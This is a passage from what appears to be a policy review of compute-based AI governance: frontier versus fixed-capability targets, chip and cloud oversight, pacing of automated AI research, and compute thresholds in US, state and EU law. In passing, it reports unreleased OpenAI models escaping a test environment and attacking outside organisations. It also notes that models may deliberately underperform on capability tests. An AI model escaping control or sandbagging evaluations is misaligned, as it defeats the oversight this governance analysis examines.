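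### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

The clearest statement of the separation came in 2025 from Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner disagreed that governments must keep models that could enable catastrophic attacks from spreading, a position Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had recently defended. She accepted the premises of the argument for it, which she had often heard from people concerned about AI safety. She agreed that AI is improving at programming and scientific research, and could at some point make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon. She also agreed that enough people would want to try, that society cannot reliably prevent such attacks, and that even one could be catastrophic.

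Her reason was that policies can have two kinds of target. A *frontier target* concerns whichever systems are the most advanced at the time. A government that wants to know how quickly AI is approaching human-level ability in all areas has a frontier target, and can focus on the systems that use the most compute. A *fixed-capability target* concerns a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid or produce smallpox in a garage. That ability may be extremely expensive at first, but it soon becomes cheaper and more widely available. A government that wants to keep it from terrorists has to control access to every model that has it, including models far from the frontier.

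Toner illustrated the difference with uranium. Sastry and colleagues had already compared compute with uranium, and found the comparison imperfect but encouraging. Enriching uranium and training a large model are both difficult and expensive, governments can potentially monitor both, and no terrorist has used a nuclear weapon in the nearly 80 years since their invention. Toner asked her readers to imagine that nuclear technology kept improving, so that a small weapon needed less and less uranium, enriched to lower and lower levels. At first, governments could track large quantities of uranium and the most advanced enrichment plants. As the requirements fell, they would have to watch more and more people and materials. Eventually they would have to scrutinise anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains tiny amounts of uranium. The controls would become both more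 invasive and less effective. Toner thinks AI has developed in this way, though nuclear technology has not.

In support, she wrote that a gaming chip in a laptop can often do a task that required a world-class computing cluster just a couple of years earlier. This is more persuasive for running models with released weights than for training new ones. Sastry and colleagues noted in their own comparison that uranium has no parallel to released weights. Published designs for nuclear weapons have often not been enough to let anyone build a weapon.

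Pilz and colleagues had organised their discussion around groups of developers and what they could do. Toner instead classified the aims of policy, and could therefore judge the same tool differently depending on its purpose. In Toner's view, export controls on chips are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight of them in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many organisations can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. Toner also doubted that restrictions in a chip's built-in software would stop terrorists, but thought such features might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on advanced AI.

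Some people had told Toner that the frontier matters for misuse too, because defenders with the best models can protect everyone against attackers with older ones. Heim had expressed much the same hope in 2023. Toner agreed that this could work to some extent in some cases, but she saw it as one part of a larger effort to prepare during the "adaptation buffer", her term for the period before a capability spreads. She also supported limited attempts to lengthen that period. For example, society gains time when companies keep their newest models private and open equivalents follow months or years later.

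Toner did not claim that this would be enough. She was not optimistic about society's chances if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years. She also found that many advocates of non-proliferation, when pressed, wanted only to delay access by a year or two, which is close to her own position. She was arguing against trying to prevent misuse by restricting access indefinitely.

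Toner left out the danger that AI systems might themselves escape human control. She argued that people have a lot of experience adapting to technologies that criminals misuse, but none with machines more capable than themselves. Her distinction still applies to part of this danger, as Pilz and colleagues' earlier discussion shows. If models above a certain level of performance turn out to be uncontrollable, falling costs will allow more and more developers to build one, even if the leading companies refrain. Preventing this would be a fixed-capability target, which a government could not achieve just by watching whichever companies were in the lead.

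### Separate headings without the same reasoning

*AI governance and strategy*, which Barnard and Robertson compiled after the European Union passed its AI Act, collects research agendas and open questions under ten headings. Compute governance and misuse have separate headings, but unlike the earlier papers, Barnard and Robertson do not base the separation on falling training costs.

They expected chips to become less clearly a bottleneck, and wanted more research on how compute governance could fail. But their main doubt was about the frontier. Only a few labs were leading even before training became too expensive for fairly large firms, which suggests that something other than compute was holding the other firms back. If so, controlling access to the best chips might have less effect on who can build leading models than supporters of compute governance expect.

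Barnard also doubted that people worried about existential risk should pay much attention to misuse. He reasoned that if advances in AI made large attacks much more likely, there should be many terrorist attacks using malicious software, and as far as he knew there were few. He therefore questioned whether enough people would attempt such attacks, which Toner accepted. Neither Barnard nor Robertson had held a research post in AI governance, and they presented the list as mostly reflecting Barnard's priorities, so it is weak evidence of what the field as a whole believed.

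Heim (2025), in *Day 2 Opening Remarks*, set out priorities for technical work on AI governance but did not himself mention the separation. Speaking in Washington in May 2025 to 200 or 300 people, including hardware engineers, he asked for research on trends in AI, analysis of what they mean for policy, and technical mechanisms such as ways to check where chips are. Above all he wanted more work on verification, so that governments would no longer have to take the word of AI companies or other countries. He also rejected the conclusion many had drawn from DeepSeek's cheaply trained models that compute no longer mattered.

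A short speech to engineers does not prove that he had changed his mind about proliferation. But most of the mechanisms he asked for suit frontier targets better than fixed-capability ones. If a company can prove what it is computing in a large data centre, a government learns something about the next leading model, but nothing about what someone else is doing with an older model and a few chips at home.

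## What can compute-based oversight still do at the frontier?

Leading developers spend much of what they save from cheaper training on larger runs, so the best models still come from a few expensive runs that need very large data centres. Five American companies owned most of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad is also concentrated in a few places. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, about 94% of the compute that Epoch AI tracks at overseas sites with probable Chinese tenants is at three data-centre sites in Johor, Malaysia.

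The largest training runs may become even easier to spot. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, cites a projection that a single run could need 4 to 14 gigawatts of power by 2030, while a large nuclear reactor produces about one. A government that wants to monitor only runs this large can ignore almost all computer owners, however efficient training becomes.

### Reports and tests

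The simplest mechanism is a report in which the developer tells a government agency that it is carrying out a large training run and how much compute the run will use. The American executive order of October 2023 required such reports until the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. An agency that receives such a report learns who is training a large model and can ask questions before the model is finished, but it can't tell from the report what the model will be able to do.

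A regulator may not know whether a developer's report is accurate. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) compared oversight arrangements in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all of them relied on figures from developers. None had an independent technical way to check those figures or to find out whether a developer had left out a training run.

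The EU also uses the size of a training run to decide which developers have duties beyond reporting. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than a set amount of compute. The developer must then assess the risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. This is a sensible use of a coarse measure, because the threshold only determines which models are assessed, and the developer must still establish what they can do. But the threshold misses models that gain much of their ability in other ways, such as distillation from a larger model or extra computation when the model is used.

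The UK government's AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release, with the developers' agreement. This arrangement doesn't rely on a threshold that could go out of date, but developers can refuse to take part.

### Customer checks

Cloud providers can confirm some of what developers report. Their records show how many chips each customer rents and for how long, how the chips are connected, and how much power they draw. Know-your-customer checks, an idea from banking, attach a verified identity to these records. Before renting out a large cluster, the provider finds out who owns and runs the customer's company and what the company wants the chips for. The provider then adds up the customer's chip-hours and raises a warning when the total approaches a legal threshold.

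Software can also infer from the records what kind of work the chips are doing. Researchers have built classifiers that recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but Ansari points out that they achieved this in cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who try to disguise their work.

A cloud provider sees only its own customers, so it may not notice a developer who divides a project among several providers. It also cannot see what developers do on their own chips. This second gap is important at the frontier because some of the largest developers belong to the same companies as the cloud providers. For example, a government would learn little about Google DeepMind from a customer check carried out by Google.

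Until late 2026, American export controls restricted selling chips but mostly not renting them out. As Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains, the responsible agency had decided in 2009 that its export regulations did not apply to computing power supplied over a network. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country. According to IFP, the White House claims that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model, on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

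The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know that it will give companies from China, or certain other countries, access to a significant amount of computing power. ChinaTalk calculates that the limit equals about 760 H100 chips, which is tiny by the standards of frontier training. Suppliers must also ask whether a data centre's customers include such companies. If the data centre cannot or will not give enough information, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

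An earlier rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, made some chip exports to China conditional on checks against unauthorised remote access.

The November rule is meant to hold back Chinese developers and does not address model safety. But it requires data centres to find out who is renting their large clusters, which a frontier regulator would also want to know. The caseload seems manageable, since the Bureau of Industry and Security expects only about a hundred additional licence applications a year.

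ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of what it could use to train its most advanced models. It calls these numbers illustrative, but has greater doubts about whether the rule can be enforced. The rule exempts compute used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users, and a broad reading of this exemption could allow a lot of other use. Intermediaries have also obtained chips for Chinese companies before. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional tenth of China's rented compute that the rule blocks delays the growth of its frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028.

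### Registries of chips and clusters

A government can track the hardware instead of starting with customers. The 2023 executive order did this for very large clusters. A chip registry would be more detailed, with a unique identifier for each advanced chip when it left the factory. The chip's owners would then record every sale and transfer until it was destroyed. Fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023, so tracking would start at only a few sites. IFP recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security build a registry from the information chipmakers hold about their customers.

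Chips could also help verify their own location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and measures how long the answer takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server, and measurements from several servers narrow down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years. The proposed Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in 2026, and senators added a version to the annual defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*.

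A registry doesn't cover undeclared chips. Governments can search for them with satellite images, infrared sensors and electricity records, and a data centre big enough for frontier training is hard to hide. But high, steady power demand could also come from climate simulations or financial modelling. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misclassify such work as AI training. Even a complete registry would not show what the chips were computing.

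### Verifying an agreement between states

A regulator can threaten companies in its own country with legal action if they give false information, and IFP thinks this may already be enough to enforce domestic rules. Governments have no such legal power over each other. If the United States and China agreed to limit some kind of AI development, each would want evidence that the other was complying, but neither would want to reveal its models or military secrets.

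IFP describes several ways to provide this evidence. Meters on a data centre's equipment could record limited information, such as power draw, that would let the other side infer what type of work was running. Secure components inside the chips could confirm particular claims about how the chips were used. An automated system could rerun a small sample of the computations to check whether the results matched, much as in Shavit's 2023 scheme. A trusted AI system could inspect confidential material, answer a narrow question such as whether anyone had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory.

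All these methods apply only to data centres the other side knows about. IFP therefore wants American intelligence agencies to get better at finding foreign compute themselves, much as they already track nuclear material. It also says that none of the technologies is mature and that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on them. If governments wanted a reliable agreement today, they would probably have to use large-scale inspections or shut data centres down.

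Ansari, a computing researcher at the University of Chester, reviewed the engineering and policy literature and rated 20 hardware-level mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table gives examples from each readiness level. Some mechanisms belong to more than one level because a simple version exists but a more secure one does not.

| Readiness | What this means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Working systems or functional prototypes exist | Cloud usage records, power monitoring, physical inspections, suspension of cloud accounts, export controls, reporting rules |
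| Near term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Customer checks coordinated between providers, chip registries, software-based location checks |
| Needs research | Technically plausible, but no working prototype | Secure meters that count a chip's operations, proof of how a developer trained a model, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Training runs that start only after several parties approve them cryptographically |

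Most of what works today helps a government monitor or restrict companies in its own jurisdiction. Mechanisms that could support a treaty are generally further from being usable. Physical inspection is an exception because it needs no new technology, but it takes many people and cannot be continuous.

Some of the necessary parts are already on the market. Nvidia's H100 has a secure area that can confirm which software the chip is running, although the implementations Ansari reviewed did not yet work across several chips, and a frontier training run needs thousands. The H100 also has counters that track its operations. Nvidia designed them to help find faults, so they offer little protection against an owner who wants to falsify the count.

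Ansari does not think the hardware has to be tamper-proof. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but doing this to thousands would be impractical. For a treaty, it may be enough that tampering leaves traces inspectors can find, as with the seals and cameras that nuclear inspectors use. A flaw deliberately hidden in a whole production run would be a more serious threat.

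Time is a bigger problem. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that the new chips would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If the companies began in January 2027, the chips would reach that point between mid-2032 and early 2035. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Any verified agreement before then will have to depend mostly on inspections, intelligence and equipment that can be added to existing data centres.

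The delay could also make the mechanisms harder to introduce. Governments can require them in most of the world's chips only while a few companies make them, but China is investing heavily in its own production. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and it is unclear whether the method can scale as leading models grow. Ansari warns that if it does, large training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade.

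Remote off-switches also face a political objection, because they would give the countries that design and make chips, above all the United States, power over everyone who buys them. Many governments would refuse to accept them. Designers have suggested requiring several states to agree before anyone can disable a chip, but nobody has worked out the details.

### From dangerous models to the pace of research

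Reporting rules and evaluation duties were mostly a way to find out about dangerous models before the public could use them. During 2026, attention moved to how companies use their most capable models internally, especially to develop the next ones. In July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,386 signatories. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

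In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also cited an incident in July, when unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and attacked outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. A record of large training runs would not have revealed this danger, because it came from what the models did while running. According to IFP, the AI safety laws of California and New York would not have required OpenAI to disclose the incident either.

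The evidence that AI is already accelerating its own progress is mixed. Anthropic's measurements suggest that its recent Mythos models set a new, higher trend, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. IFP considers rapid progress towards automated research well supported but is much less sure how much this will speed up AI progress.

"Pacing" also has several meanings. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as moderating when developers in one country or worldwide build AI above a specified level of capability. It suggests that the United States could begin alone, since the American models that Chinese companies could learn from or steal would then be less advanced. Under IFP's more conditional proposal, experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds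 for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and compute to safety research, to strengthening society's defences, or to spreading the benefits of existing models. AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count withholding a finished model from the public as pacing, because the company can keep improving its models internally. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training, but a group of academics wants a halt. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes their plan for chips that can run existing models but cannot efficiently train new ones.

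### Watching chips or watching companies

Automated research is hard to recognise from compute records. It involves running many copies of an existing model, which write code and start experiments. To an outside monitor, this could look like ordinary inference and many modest training runs, none of which need be large enough to require reporting.

This may be why Amodei's first step relies on outside evaluators rather than compute monitoring. He wants every frontier company to admit a permanent team of them, for example from the research organisation METR, and give them much the same access as employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks similarly. Amodei committed Anthropic to this and asked governments to require it of the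 others. IFP likewise recommends placing staff from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, inside the companies.

Amodei's second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Evaluators could check most of this too, although some forms of coordination would need legal help from governments. Compute verification becomes much more important in his third step, an understanding with authoritarian governments. China and the United States are unlikely to give each other's evaluators free access to their laboratories, so each would need evidence that it could collect from outside or through equipment that both sides trusted.

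IFP's plan needs evidence from both data-centre meters and company records. Meters might show that a company had moved chips from training to inference after crossing a threshold, but not whether the inference was serving customers or running automated researchers. Evaluators could check this in the company's records. IFP also wants companies to publish how they divide their compute between such uses, though it opposes requiring this by law.

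On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would rather block models that exceed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety than cap computing power. He gave no specific thresholds, and regulators would have to test models to apply such a rule. His company, Anthropic, would be subject to any compute cap, so it is not a neutral judge of the choice. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next frontier models, except for safety work.

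Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that improves later models' capabilities. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers two weeks almost absurdly short, given the dangers Amodei describes.

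These two measures would require different checks. A monitor with good data on Anthropic's clusters might be able to tell whether a very large training run had begun in November. It probably could not tell whether a new model had helped with forbidden research in its first 14 days, because the same chips could be running the same model for permitted work. Checking that would require access to the company's internal records.

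The United States and China do not yet have an agreement that would use this kind of verification. Their planned system for warning each other of serious AI incidents was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). When they met in Shenzhen later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Counting chips would not help much, because the number of chips in a command centre does not show whether humans take part in the decisions made there.

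## Where was the boundary drawn?

Training reports, customer checks and resident evaluators all need a rule for whom they cover, and there are four main candidates. A *fixed compute threshold* covers every model whose training took more than a set number of operations. A *frontier-relative threshold* rises with the largest training run so far, and might cover every model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. A *capability threshold* covers models that can do something specific and dangerous, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. An *entity-based* rule covers developers above a certain size, whichever models they train.

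Lawmakers have mostly chosen fixed compute thresholds, sometimes adding a test of the developer's size. A number of operations is easy to write into a statute, but what it represents becomes less clear within a few years as costs fall and the frontier advances.

### The numbers in law

The American executive order of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold to take effect, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The 10^26 threshold was aimed at future models. Heim and Koessler noted in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that no developer had officially reported a model above it by July 2024.

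The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework shortly before Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. This export rule placed requirements on "controlled models" above the same 10^26 threshold. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, so both federal uses of the figure are gone. California's legislature also adopted the figure in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it.

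Some state laws still use the threshold of 10^26 operations. By August 2026, three states had enacted statutes on frontier developers' safety frameworks, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. California's SB 53 came first, followed by laws in New York and Illinois. SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish certain information on release and report serious incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also write and publish a full safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

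The European Union set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and the duties attached to it have applied since August 2025. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can then try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users.

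The EU's definition therefore moves with the frontier, but its compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission uses its power to change it. Ansari points out that the Act contains no formula for adjusting the threshold. It was still 10^25 in April 2026, although Erben and colleagues had recommended raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the California and New York laws with the EU's rules and several voluntary frameworks. It finds that they take broadly similar approaches to governing frontier AI but differ in what they cover.

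### Compute as a first filter

Heim and his co-author Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds on narrow grounds. They call compute only "a very crude proxy" for risk, because it is a coarse guide even to capabilities, and risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

The great advantage of a training compute threshold is that a regulator can get the figure early. A developer planning a run that will cost tens of millions of dollars has to estimate the compute in advance, so it can notify the government and secure its systems before training begins. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model. A developer also can't easily avoid the rule by using less compute, because the same methods would then produce a worse model.

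Heim and Koessler therefore recommend two stages. Compute is used first to identify a small number of models, whose developers must notify the regulator, test for dangerous capabilities and assess the risks. The test results then determine which safeguards the developer needs. If a model proves harmless, its developer should be able to drop any precautions taken in the meantime. EU law already treats online platforms in roughly this way. A platform with 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the risks it creates, but is not presumed to be harmful because of its size.

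The general principle is that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to compute and concludes that a compute threshold should never decide whether a developer may go ahead with a risky activity.

Some proposals would impose more requirements on models above a compute threshold. Under *Certified Safe* (2024), a regulator would have to authorise any training run above a large threshold before it began, and then certify the finished model before release, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. Experiments on the model would determine the final decision. But the developer of a harmless model above the threshold would still have to go through the whole process, and *Certified Safe* lists the possibility that compute may fail to filter out safe models as one of its five main challenges.

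### Three years in the life of a threshold

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations, and algorithms become three times as efficient every year. After three years, a developer can reach the same capability with 10^26 ÷ 3^3 operations, or about 3.7 × 10^24, which is below both the American and European thresholds. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the original run would cost about $70 million and the later one $2.6 million. If chips also became twice as cost-effective every two years, the later run would cost less than $1 million.

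The table tracks this capability alongside two ways of drawing the line. In it, the largest training run is assumed to start at 10^26 operations and grow fivefold a year, the rate given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The frontier-relative line is one tenth of the largest run's compute.

| Years after the capability appears | Compute needed for the capability | Fixed line | Frontier-relative line |
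|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^27 |

The compute needed for the capability falls below the fixed threshold after 2.1 years, or after 1.3 years if algorithms improve sixfold a year. It falls below the frontier-relative threshold after ten months, and by the third year that threshold is more than 300 times the compute needed. A frontier-relative threshold is therefore a very bad way to track an older dangerous capability, though that is not its purpose.

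Only better algorithms cause a fixed threshold to miss dangerous models in this way. Cheaper chips instead let more developers afford 10^25 operations, so a fixed threshold covers a growing number of models far from the frontier. Heim and Koessler think the AI Act may conflate the two effects, because it requires the Commission to take account of "increased hardware efficiency" when it updates the threshold.

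### How many models will cross the line?

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how quickly the caseload will grow. They first projected that the total compute available for AI would increase about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two annual growth rates: 3.4-fold, from another researcher's detailed forecast, and 6.3-fold, the rate at which training compute grew between 2017 and 2023. The forecast received three times as much weight. They then assumed that 40% of the total would go to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to running models, research experiments and other uses.

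Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in the recent past. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest took about 90% of training compute. The largest single model could take from 5% to 50% of a year's training compute. This share greatly affects the result, because a run that takes half the total leaves little for other models of similar size. For each size range, the simulation draws models at random until the compute for that range runs out. Kumar and Manning ran the simulation 1,000 times.

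| By the end of | Models above 10^25 (90% interval) | Models above 10^26 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The early counts fit the forecast well. The simulation's median for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10^25, and Epoch AI had found 24. In April 2025 there were about 30 above 10^25 and two above 10^26, almost exactly what steady growth towards the end-of-2025 medians would have produced. But these counts test only the first few months of a four-year forecast.

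Kumar and Manning also ran their simulation for 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% interval. They consider this strong support, but it is weaker than it looks because they built the simulation using data from the same years and some of the intervals are very wide. For models above 10^23 operations in 2023, the interval ran from 36 to 128, and the actual count was 54.

The forecast counts models rather than legal obligations. It probably misses some models, since it relies on a database of notable ones. Companies that modify someone else's model may also take on duties. But the forecast may include some models that the EU's rules don't cover, since the rules don't apply to models available only elsewhere and may not apply to image and video generators. The European Commission could also change the threshold. Still, a regulator that planned for the 30 models of April 2025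 would be badly understaffed by 2028 on any of these figures.

A frontier-relative line would give the regulator a steadier workload. Kumar and Manning expect a median of 14 to 16 new models each year within a factor of ten of the largest run, with no clear trend between 2025 and 2028. Their medians for the fixed line of 10^25 imply close to 50 new models in 2028. A narrower band, within a factor of about three of the largest, would give the regulator six to eight models a year. All of these numbers are uncertain, and the 90% interval for the factor-of-ten band runs from six to 35.

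A line that moved constantly would leave developers unsure whether they were covered. Kumar and Manning's example avoids this by fixing the line for three months at a time, based on the largest model at the start of each period. The regulator would still need to know how large that model was, which leading developers often keep secret. It would probably have to require developers to report model sizes before it could tell which of them the reporting rules covered.

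Regulators could instead lower the threshold by a factor of three each year to keep covering the capability that first worried them, but they would then have to supervise far more developers. At the end of 2023, Kumar and Manning's database contained four models above 10^25 operations, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23, and it is least complete for the smaller models. Raising the threshold keeps the caseload down but leaves out more and more models that have the capability. Heim and Koessler describe this as a dilemma but add that a threefold reduction each year is the most that could be necessary. If society has learned to defend itself against a capability, there is less reason to keep covering every model that has it.

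### Does compute predict risk well enough?

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker rejects compute thresholds as "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for any fixed number to be useful. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. To justify either number, a government would have needed to predict which dangerous abilities appear at which scale. Researchers have a poor record of predicting this, and their scaling laws often rest on fewer than 100 models.

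Hooker also shows that small models are improving quickly. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best average score by a model with fewer than 13 billion parameters (weights) rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem, because they are based on parameters rather than operations, and a developer can use a lot of compute to train a small model on more data. But part of the improvement does come from better data and training methods, which a compute threshold doesn't measure.

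Her practical objections are harder to dismiss. Some models have many specialised parts but use only a few for any given input, and the laws did not specify whether to count the compute used to train all of them. Developers often further train models published by other companies, which makes total training compute hard to calculate. Two models trained with the same compute fall on the same side of the threshold even if only one has had safety training. The executive order's separate threshold for biology was especially easy to avoid, since a developer could keep biological sequences to just under half of the training data. At least one biological model had exceeded that threshold sixfold without being clearly more dangerous than its predecessors.

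Hooker would replace fixed numbers with a ranking. Each year, regulators would score models on an index of several measures, possibly including compute, and examine the top 5% to 10%. The EU defines the risk of poverty in a similar way, as an income below 60% of the median, so the line moves as wages change. Regulators could also compare biological models only with each other. Because the percentage would be fixed, the number of models examined would rise with the number released. It would also depend heavily on which models regulators chose to rank.

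Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands what thresholds do in existing laws. Crossing a threshold mostly requires a developer to notify, test and report, so it matters little that some of the models covered are safe. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that registering a model with the government is a small burden, and that thresholds based on cost or compute "may be the only tenable proxy available" until government agencies can evaluate AI systems well. An index like Hooker's would need test results, which do not exist before training.

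This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover too many models. It does much less about the dangerous models they miss, because a model that the first filter excludes never reaches the tests meant to correct the filter's mistakes.

Part of the reply is also out of date. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because later stages usually added about 1%, and at most about 14% in any large model that they knew of. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained through trial and error to reason before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite industry estimates that later stages had grown to 10 to 20% of training compute and would keep growing. The EU and California count these stages but leave out the compute used for inference, a gap that *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*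 (2025) points out.

### Measuring capabilities directly

A test of what a model can do is closer to what regulators care about than a count of the operations used to train it. If regulators could write "able to help a novice make a pathogen" into law and check it reliably, they would not need the count. Heim and Koessler give several reasons why regulators can't yet do this. Proving that a model lacks an ability is very hard, since a slight change in the wording of a question can produce a much better answer. Developers can choose tests that suit them or train a model to do badly on a particular test. A model might even underperform deliberately.

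Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a developer took on legal duties only when it found a dangerous property, it would have a reason not to look for one. Better tests would not solve this problem. The public currently depends on the same developers for most of what it knows about these dangers.

Researchers have also proposed adjusting compute for progress in algorithms. A model has four times the *effective compute* of GPT-4, for example, if matching its performance with GPT-4's methods would have taken four times GPT-4's training compute. A threshold set in effective compute would in principle stay at the same level of ability as algorithms improved. But the result depends on the measure of performance, and researchers have not agreed on one. Regulators would also need information about methods that developers would rather keep secret. Heim and Koessler think effective compute can help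 companies decide when to pause a training run and test the model, but they advise governments not to use it for now.

### Regulating the developer

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies rather than models. The law would cover any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. They expected only five to ten firms to be involved in frontier development in the United States.

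One of their reasons is that training compute is becoming hard to define. Developers use existing models to produce training data for new ones, and it is unclear whether this computation should count. The same goes for a failed run that has to restart from an earlier point. They also imagine a developer whose regulated model discovers a much better network design, which the developer then uses to train a powerful new model below the threshold. Lawmakers could decide whether the new model is covered, but each American state might decide differently. Companies would have an incentive to exploit the details, and regulators would spend their time checking compute calculations.

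Ball and Ramakrishnan's other main reason is that some dangers are not tied to any single model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method and build its own models with it. An employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, although none of them is above the line. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, which American regulators supervise largely as institutions. A financial product can become risky overnight if the bank behind it is badly run, whereas a packet of pills does not become more dangerous because the manufacturer changes its procedures after shipping it. They think widely used AI systems are more like the financial product, because such systems need constant monitoring and protection against new attacks.

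Spending is also easier for legislators to follow than training methods, and the list of big spenders changes more slowly than the list of leading models. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. A government would have to revise it from time to time and decide which research counts.

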